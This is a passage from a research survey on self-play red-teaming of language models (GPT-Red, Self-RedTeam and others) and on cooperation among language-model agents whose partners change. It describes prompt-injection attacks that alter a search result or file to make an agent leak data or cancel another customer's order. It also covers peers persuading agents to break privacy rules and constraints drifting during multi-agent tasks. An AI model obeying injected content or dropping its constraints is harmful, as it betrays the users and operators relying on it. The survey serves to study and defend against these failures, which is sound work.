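In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) also object to the zero-sum reward. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about harmful requests. They use separate models for attacker and defender, and reward the attacker for getting a harmful request answered or a harmless one deflected. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) argues the opposite, that a zero-sum score stabilises self-play within one model.

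### GPT-Red: one attacker and many defenders

OpenAI used a similar game on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that mainly looks for prompt injections. They reported in July 2026 that training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

In each round, the system picks a task, a defender and a harmful goal, such as leaking simulated private data. The attacker may change only one piece of material the defender will read, for example one search result or a few unprivileged files. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. The defender then continues its task with the altered material, and both models learn from the result.

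For prompt injections, the attacker earns a reward if its submission obeys the rules and achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and finishes its original task. These rewards are often not exact opposites, because a defender that leaks nothing but abandons its task has not fully succeeded. In a smaller set of exercises on jailbreaks, a judge rates how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this rating, and the defender tries to lower it.

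In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Against one opponent, an attacker that has found a reliable weakness gains little by finding another. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, much like the populations used for StarCraft. In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

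In a smaller experiment, they also tested whether the attacker needs to learn at all. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test and revise its drafts, and an attacker trained by self-play. The defender that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against almost all versions of the defender, old and new, so there was little sign of the forgetting that affected the sumo robots.

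OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of a new model, GPT-5.6. The tests held out from this training included stronger attacks, unfamiliar datasets and an entire field, software coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, though some of the tests used only attacks chosen for their success against other models. After the researchers corrected a grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every attack in another set, which people had written for a 2025 competition.

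The improvement over earlier models cannot be attributed to GPT-Red alone, because OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2 and successive models differ in many other ways.

GPT-Red also worked outside simulation, achieving all three of its goals against an AI agent that ran a real vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. One goal was to cancel another customer's order. The harm was small but real, whereas most results in this field are counts of a judge's labels or of actions in a simulator.

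### Attackers trained against the finished defender

The 2025 competition attacks were a fixed set, written before GPT-5.6 existed. In a harder, adaptive test, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly and could revise its drafts after seeing the model's responses. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. However, GPT-Red had trained against defenders up to GPT-5.5, not against the finished GPT-5.6.

To repeat the test that retrained versions of KataGo failed, OpenAI would have to freeze GPT-5.6, continue training GPT-Red against it, and train a new attacker from a different starting point. If both attackers then had low success rates, that would be much stronger evidence of robustness, though still not proof.

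The tests of Self-RedTeam also lacked an attacker trained against the finished model. Liu and colleagues instead used three automated attack methods that search for prompts that work against it. For the largest Qwen model, one method's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. In a multi-turn test with 50 harmful requests, the success rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

A defender can also look strong because its attacker was weak. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained separate attackers and defenders. Their algorithm learns from differences in score within a group of replies, so if almost every attack fails, the replies score alike and the defender learns little. When they trained the attacker in advance, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the finished defender 21.8% of the time on average. When they started with an untrained attacker,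 the average rose to 32.1% and results varied much more across the three runs.

Even with this preparation, the attacks became less varied during training. Two techniques for preserving randomness did not prevent this, because they worked on individual words and the attacker could vary its words without changing its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this lack of variety may explain why their defender still failed on about a quarter of the DAN prompts.

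### Independent tests of Self-RedTeam

Other teams have tested Self-RedTeam on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Wen and colleagues downloaded the released version and used a different judge, Qwen3Guard. Paulus and colleagues included the method in their comparison, and Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated those figures. Each cell gives the result before and after Self-RedTeam training. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless prompts that look dangerous.

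| Evaluation | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Retest with Qwen3Guard | 70.1% → 44.2% | 32.7% → 32.3% | 94.0% → 90.4% |
| Comparison by Paulus and colleagues | 85.9% → 41.1% | 39.3% → 36.6% | 95.6% → 82.8% |

The improvement on WildJailbreak held up in both retests, but the improvement on DAN almost disappeared. The model also became less willing to answer harmless prompts, whereas the original evaluation had found it slightly more willing. Differences in settings or model version may explain part of this. Wen and colleagues' multi-turn attacker still succeeded on 89.9% of harmful requests, down from 94.9%.

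Their own method, MAGIC, uses separate models for attacker and defender and lowered that figure to 85.4%. It did much better against single prompts, where attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time on WildJailbreak and 4.3% on DAN. Training the two sides together can therefore make a model harder to attack with one prompt but still leave it vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

### Who decides what is unsafe

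The same untrained Qwen model failed on 86.4% of WildJailbreak attacks in the original evaluation and on 70.1% in the retest with Qwen3Guard. Other settings may also have differed, but the gap shows how uncertain an absolute failure rate can be. If the judge fails to flag some kind of harmful reply during training, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it. A test with the same judge will also miss this weakness.

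To check whether the gains depended on a single judge, Liu and colleagues trained with Qwen3Guard and tested with WildGuard. Eight of eleven safety scores were better than when WildGuard was used for both, so the gains did not come only from fitting one judge, though two judges can still miss the same failures. Many of OpenAI's prompt-injection exercises avoid some of this difficulty because a program can check whether the defender revealed a secret number or broke a rule about its output. Harmful advice is harder to check this way.

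### The cost in usefulness

A model that refuses more can score better on every attack while becoming less useful. On the largest Qwen model, self-play without the added conversation data lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 27.2%. But the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's also fell, from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding the conversation data raised this share to 38.1% and the attack success rate to 37.2%.

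Wen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they froze their attacker, which had already trained on examples of attacks. The defender trained against the frozen attacker failed on 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 19.8% for the defender whose attacker kept learning. However, the defender whose attacker kept learning was more useful. It answered 94.5% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, compared with 81.2%, and a judge preferred its answers in 33.2% of comparisons, compared with 23.5%.

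## Language-model agents whose partners change

Unlike the attackers in the previous section, who wanted a model to fail, most agents that a model works with have ordinary goals, such as getting a better price or finishing a task. They can still change, for example when an operator upgrades one or replaces it with another company's agent. Researchers studying how language models cope with such changes mostly measure whether the agents cooperate.

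### When cooperation is a safety property

In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but if all of them do, they all do worse than if they had cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Cooperating thus lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2.

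Cooperation matters for safety when its breakdown causes harm, but it is not always desirable. Sellers who cooperate to keep prices high harm their customers, and Tewolde and colleagues warn against using their results to promote such collusion.

The first failure is that the players exhaust a shared resource. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) includes a game called Commons Harvest, in which apples stop growing back once the players have picked a patch bare. Every player has to leave the last apple, so one newcomer who takes it ends the harvest for everyone.

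The second is that a partner exploits a cooperative agent. As in the earlier games against Bully, an agent that keeps cooperating gets 0 per round instead of the 1 it could guarantee by defecting. Constant defection would protect the agent but strip the orchard. To avoid both harms, a policy has to cooperate with partners who cooperate and stop when a partner exploits it, which requires judging its partners correctly.

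### Melting Pot: a trained group among strangers

Leibo and colleagues designed Melting Pot to test whether agents trained by reinforcement learning can cope with unfamiliar co-players. Each test combines a game, called the substrate, with a background population of agents that the researchers trained separately. The agents under test, called the focal population, can train in the game without limit but do not encounter the background agents until the test.

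The main score is the average reward of the focal players:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}} \mathbb{E}\big[R_i\big],$$

where $m$ is the number of focal players, $R_i$ is the total reward of player $i$, and the expectation covers random draws from both populations.

In resident mode, the focal players are the majority, and the test shows whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to the other players' customs. Leibo and colleagues explain why both modes are needed with the example of a self-driving car maker, which cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

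In a third mode, called universalization, copies of a single policy control every player. This can expose a policy that does well only because others behave better. In the game Clean Up, berries grow only if someone cleans the river. A player who only picks berries does well as a visitor among players who clean, but a group consisting only of pickers soon runs out of berries.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. The main score excludes the background players' reward, so a focal group could score well by taking apples from everyone else. Both papers therefore suggest measuring that reward too, as a sign of the harm that trained agents might do to people.

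Leibo and colleagues also found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust with unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximise their own reward. So training agents to be generous to their group does not make them safe with a different group.

### CoopEval: one partner or a new one each round

Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games:

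- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price takes business from the other.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
- In the public goods game, three players choose whether to pay into a pool, which grows by half before they divide it equally.

When the models played each game only once, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that give selfish players a reason to cooperate.

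With repetition, the same players meet in every round, and each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every later round. A player who always cooperates can expect 2 points in each of five rounds, or 10 in total. A player who defects in the first round gets 3 points, then can expect four more rounds at 1 point each, for a total of 7.

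With reputation, each player meets randomly chosen co-players each round and sees how they behaved in recent rounds. A fuller version also shows how those co-players' earlier partners behaved. With mediation, players can let a third party choose their moves under a published rule. With contracts, players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The table gives the average payoff over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column is for a population in which the models with higher payoffs have spread, as explained below.

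| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better-paid models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition with the same co-players | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, co-players' own records | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that cooperation based on repetition "deteriorates drastically when co-players vary". Their evidence is that the average fell from 0.587 for repetition, with fixed co-players, to 0.321 or 0.227 for reputation, with new co-players each round. The reported margins of uncertainty are about 0.10 to 0.14, but both reputation averages are far below the repetition average.

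Partners changed in every round of this test, and the prompt described this arrangement, so the test did not show what happens when two agents learn to work together and one is then replaced. Each agent also saw its co-players' records with other players instead of a history that they shared. The fall in payoff therefore combines the effects of new partners, different information and a different prompt. A cleaner test would replace a partner halfway through a repeated game without changing the instructions.

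Some of the loss arose before any agent had a record to judge. In the first round with reputation, the models other than Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. The Gemini models, which had been among the best with repetition, had the lowest payoffs in both reputation conditions. The payoff for Gemini without reasoning fell from 0.650 with repetition to 0.089 with the fuller records. Other players may have exploited Gemini's early cooperation, though average payoffs alone cannot confirm this.

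The models also used the records badly. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a co-player that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with a co-player that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Fuller records led to worse results, although they should help an agent tell a selfish defection from a justified punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing fewer past rounds improved cooperation, which suggests that the models struggled to use a long history.

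### Why contracts and mediators did better

Contracts and mediators can make cooperation the best choice within a single round, so an agent does not have to predict its partner from past behaviour. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects gives the other player 2 points. A lone defector then keeps 1 of its 3 points, and the cooperator gets 2. If both defect, the transfers cancel and each gets 1. Whatever the other player does, cooperating therefore earns 2 points and defecting earns 1.

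A mediator can achieve nearly the same thing without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 points if the other player delegates, 3 if the other cooperates independently and 1 if the other defects. No other choice does better in any of these cases.

Each model wrote its own proposal for a contract or mediator, and the group then voted on which to use, so one good proposal was often enough for everyone. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. Mediation worked less well overall, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have benefited them. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best action but still chose at random, reasoning that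 it should stay unpredictable.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players, provided that reputation uses the fuller records and the chance of further rounds is high enough. The differences in the table therefore reflect how the models played. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium under each mechanism, so the theorem does not guarantee cooperation.

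Payoffs can also be uneven even when their average is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would get from universal cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous. Contracts and mediators also need someone to enforce them, and an agent that meets strangers on the open internet may have nobody to collect a payment or carry out a mediator's rule.

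### When better-paid models spread

Users may replace a model that earns little with one that earns more, which changes the partners that everyone else meets. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and updating the shares 1,000 times. If $x_i$ is the share of model $i$ and $u_i$ is its average payoff against the current population, the next share is

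$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,e^{0.1u_i}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{0.1u_j}}.$$

This is strong selection. If one model's payoff stayed 0.1 above another's throughout, its share relative to the other would grow about 22,000-fold.

Selection removed most of the remaining cooperation when there was no mechanism, but it raised payoffs almost to the maximum under repetition, mediation and contracts, where models that cooperated poorly earned less and disappeared. GPT-4o, for instance, had averaged only 0.243 under mediation.

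The simulation reused the results of games the models had already played, and no model changed its behaviour. A new model that exploited the survivors could produce a different outcome. Tewolde and colleagues also left out the reputation conditions, because a player in those conditions meets a whole population and the results cannot be split into separate pairings. It is therefore unknown whether selection would restore cooperation in the one setting where partners kept changing.

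### Concordia: unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar situations

A contest at NeurIPS 2024 applied Melting Pot's approach to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on entries from 25 teams. The scenarios, all described in text, included haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. Teams developed their agents in public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them in 14 new ones with held-out partners.

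The agents averaged 0.426, with scores normalised between the lowest and highest possible in each scenario. Only five did clearly better than a baseline the organisers called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final test. This fits the idea that the agents had adapted too closely to familiar partners, but the final test also changed the time, place and number of players, so the drop cannot be attributed to unfamiliar partners alone. Every entry had to use Gemma 2, a small 9-billion-parameter model far weaker than current ones. The contest tested the software and instructions that teams built around this model, and the agents sometimes failed because the model could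 not produce a relevant answer.

### Do the agents adapt to one another?

If an agent follows the same routine with everyone, its success with one group is weak evidence of how it will do with another. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a game that explicitly penalizes group failure. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player secretly contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining savings with probability $p$.

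A fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round, which leaves each player with 20 if the group reaches its target. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of $40(1-p)$ units. Paying therefore leaves the group better off only if $p$ is above one half.

Five models played with copies of themselves: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, and two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. All except Grok paid about a fair share whenever there was any risk. All except GPT-5.6 Luna paid even when the risk was zero and the money could not help anyone. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could mostly identify which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but they did not play accordingly.

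The models responded more to their partners than to the level of risk. Huynh and colleagues placed each model among five scripted players who always paid the same amount. For the four models other than Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments, and the level of risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. But the models usually did not respond in the most profitable way. In 1,000 games with scripted partners, including some who copied the group's average, a model played perfectly in only 186, and in all of those the best strategy was to pay a fair share.

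Some of the early payments could have been attempts to learn about the partners, but that doesn't explain payments made after the outcome was certain. When the partners never paid, Qwen wasted an average of 12.1 units and Grok 11.1 after the target was out of reach. Claude and Gemini wasted almost nothing at that stage, and GPT-5.6 Luna wasted nothing.

The most relevant test for drift replaced one member of a reliable group. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target of 120 units, but five copies with one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Because each Gemini agent contributed exactly its fair share, this left the pool at 118. Groups of Claude agents usually contributed slightly more than they had to, so they could still reach the target with a Qwen agent in the group.

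All-Gemini groups therefore looked perfectly safe because nothing had tested their lack of a margin. An extra 2 units from any one player would have covered Qwen's missing payment. This result is one of the few in the field that comes close to measuring harm, since missing the target puts all six players' savings at risk from the catastrophe.

Selection did not always help in this game. Two members of the same group face the same outcome, so the one who contributes less always ends up with more, unless catastrophe is certain and takes everything. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of only six agents, selection favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, where agents met many different groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. CoopEval's encouraging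 result may also depend on which agents compete with each other.

### Newcomers who change a group's norm

The Qwen newcomer caused failures without changing how the others behaved, since the Gemini agents kept contributing their share to the end. A newcomer can also change how the rest of the group behaves. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this with a naming game. Language-model agents met in pairs and each chose a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent could remember only its own recent meetings and could not see the whole group, but groups of 24 still settled on a shared name.

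The researchers then added agents that always used the same alternative name. When there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched to it. The number required depended on the model and on which name the group had settled on first.

A simple calculation shows why there can be a threshold. Suppose each ordinary agent in a large group uses whichever of two names most of its last five partners used. If a committed minority makes up a share $c$ of the group, and a share $x$ of all agents currently use the new name, the next share is

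$$x' = c + (1-c)\big[10x^3(1-x)^2 + 5x^4(1-x) + x^5\big].$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least three of five partners used the new name. With a committed minority of 10%, the new name stalls at about 11% of the group, but with 20% it spreads to everyone. The threshold is about 16.5%, so near that level a few more newcomers can make the whole group switch.

The naming game shows that a committed minority can overturn a convention among language models, but not how many newcomers it would take to end a norm that prevents harm. The names were harmless, and each worked as well as any other once everyone used it, whereas an agent that breaks a norm of leaving the last apple gains immediately.

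### Can peers weaken a safety constraint?

More seriously, other agents might persuade a model to give up a rule it was supposed to follow, such as keeping a customer's records private. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of systems with several language-model agents. They found considerable evidence that harmful instructions can spread from agent to agent and that a dishonest member can distort a group's decision. They found only limited direct evidence on when peers cause a lasting change in an agent's goals that matters for security, rather than a temporary change in behaviour.

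Some studies have shown that one agent can persuade another in ways that change its later behavior. Yang and colleagues count this as a security failure only if the study specifies the goal or limit being protected and shows that the interaction caused the agent to violate it. By this standard, an agent that becomes less accurate or changes its mind after a discussion has not necessarily become unsafe.

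They also recommend running the same task with the agents disconnected from each other. If an agent leaks records just as often when it works alone, its peers are not the cause. If it leaks alone but does so more often with peers, they make an existing weakness worse. If it leaks only with peers, the failure comes from the combination of agents.

A rule can also weaken over a long task, even when the partners stay the same. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift. In one of their examples, an instruction not to delete files outside a certain folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files" as agents summarise it for one another.

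In 4,979 recorded runs of language-model agents in fields such as healthcare and finance, private information appeared in the final output of 27.2% of runs, in messages between agents in 68.8%, and in shared memory in 46.7%. A filter on the final output reduced leaks there to 2.9% of runs but did not change the other two rates. Checking every message and memory entry as well reduced the share of runs with any leak from 68.9% to 5.7%. These checks ran on existing recordings, so the agents could not react to them.

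The recordings show where information leaked, but they don't show that a rule worked earlier in the task and then weakened. The agents may never have applied the rule to internal messages. Li and colleagues also did not vary the partners, so their figures don't show whether a new partner would make leaks more likely.

Changes to the prompt can also cause confusion, and their effects can be large. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude's average payment at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3. All six copies received the new instruction, so each one's partners changed too. To isolate the prompt's effect, a tester would have to change it for one copy and keep the other players' moves the same.

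To separate these causes, a tester has to vary one at a time. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of runs early in a task and in 6% late in the task, with the same partner and instructions throughout. If a new partner joins partway through and the late rate is 13%, a tester who compares that with the early rate would attribute an increase of 11 percentage points to the new partner. Comparing it with the 6% late rate from an equally long task without the partner change gives an increase of 7 points.

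The tester could then bring back the original partner to see whether the effect lasts. A model with fixed weights does not learn from a conversation the way a policy in training does, so any lasting influence must come from text it can still read, such as the conversation so far or a memory file. Deleting what the new partner wrote should remove that influence, unless the model or another agent has already copied it elsewhere. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have studied this kind of recovery much less than the spread of harmful influence.
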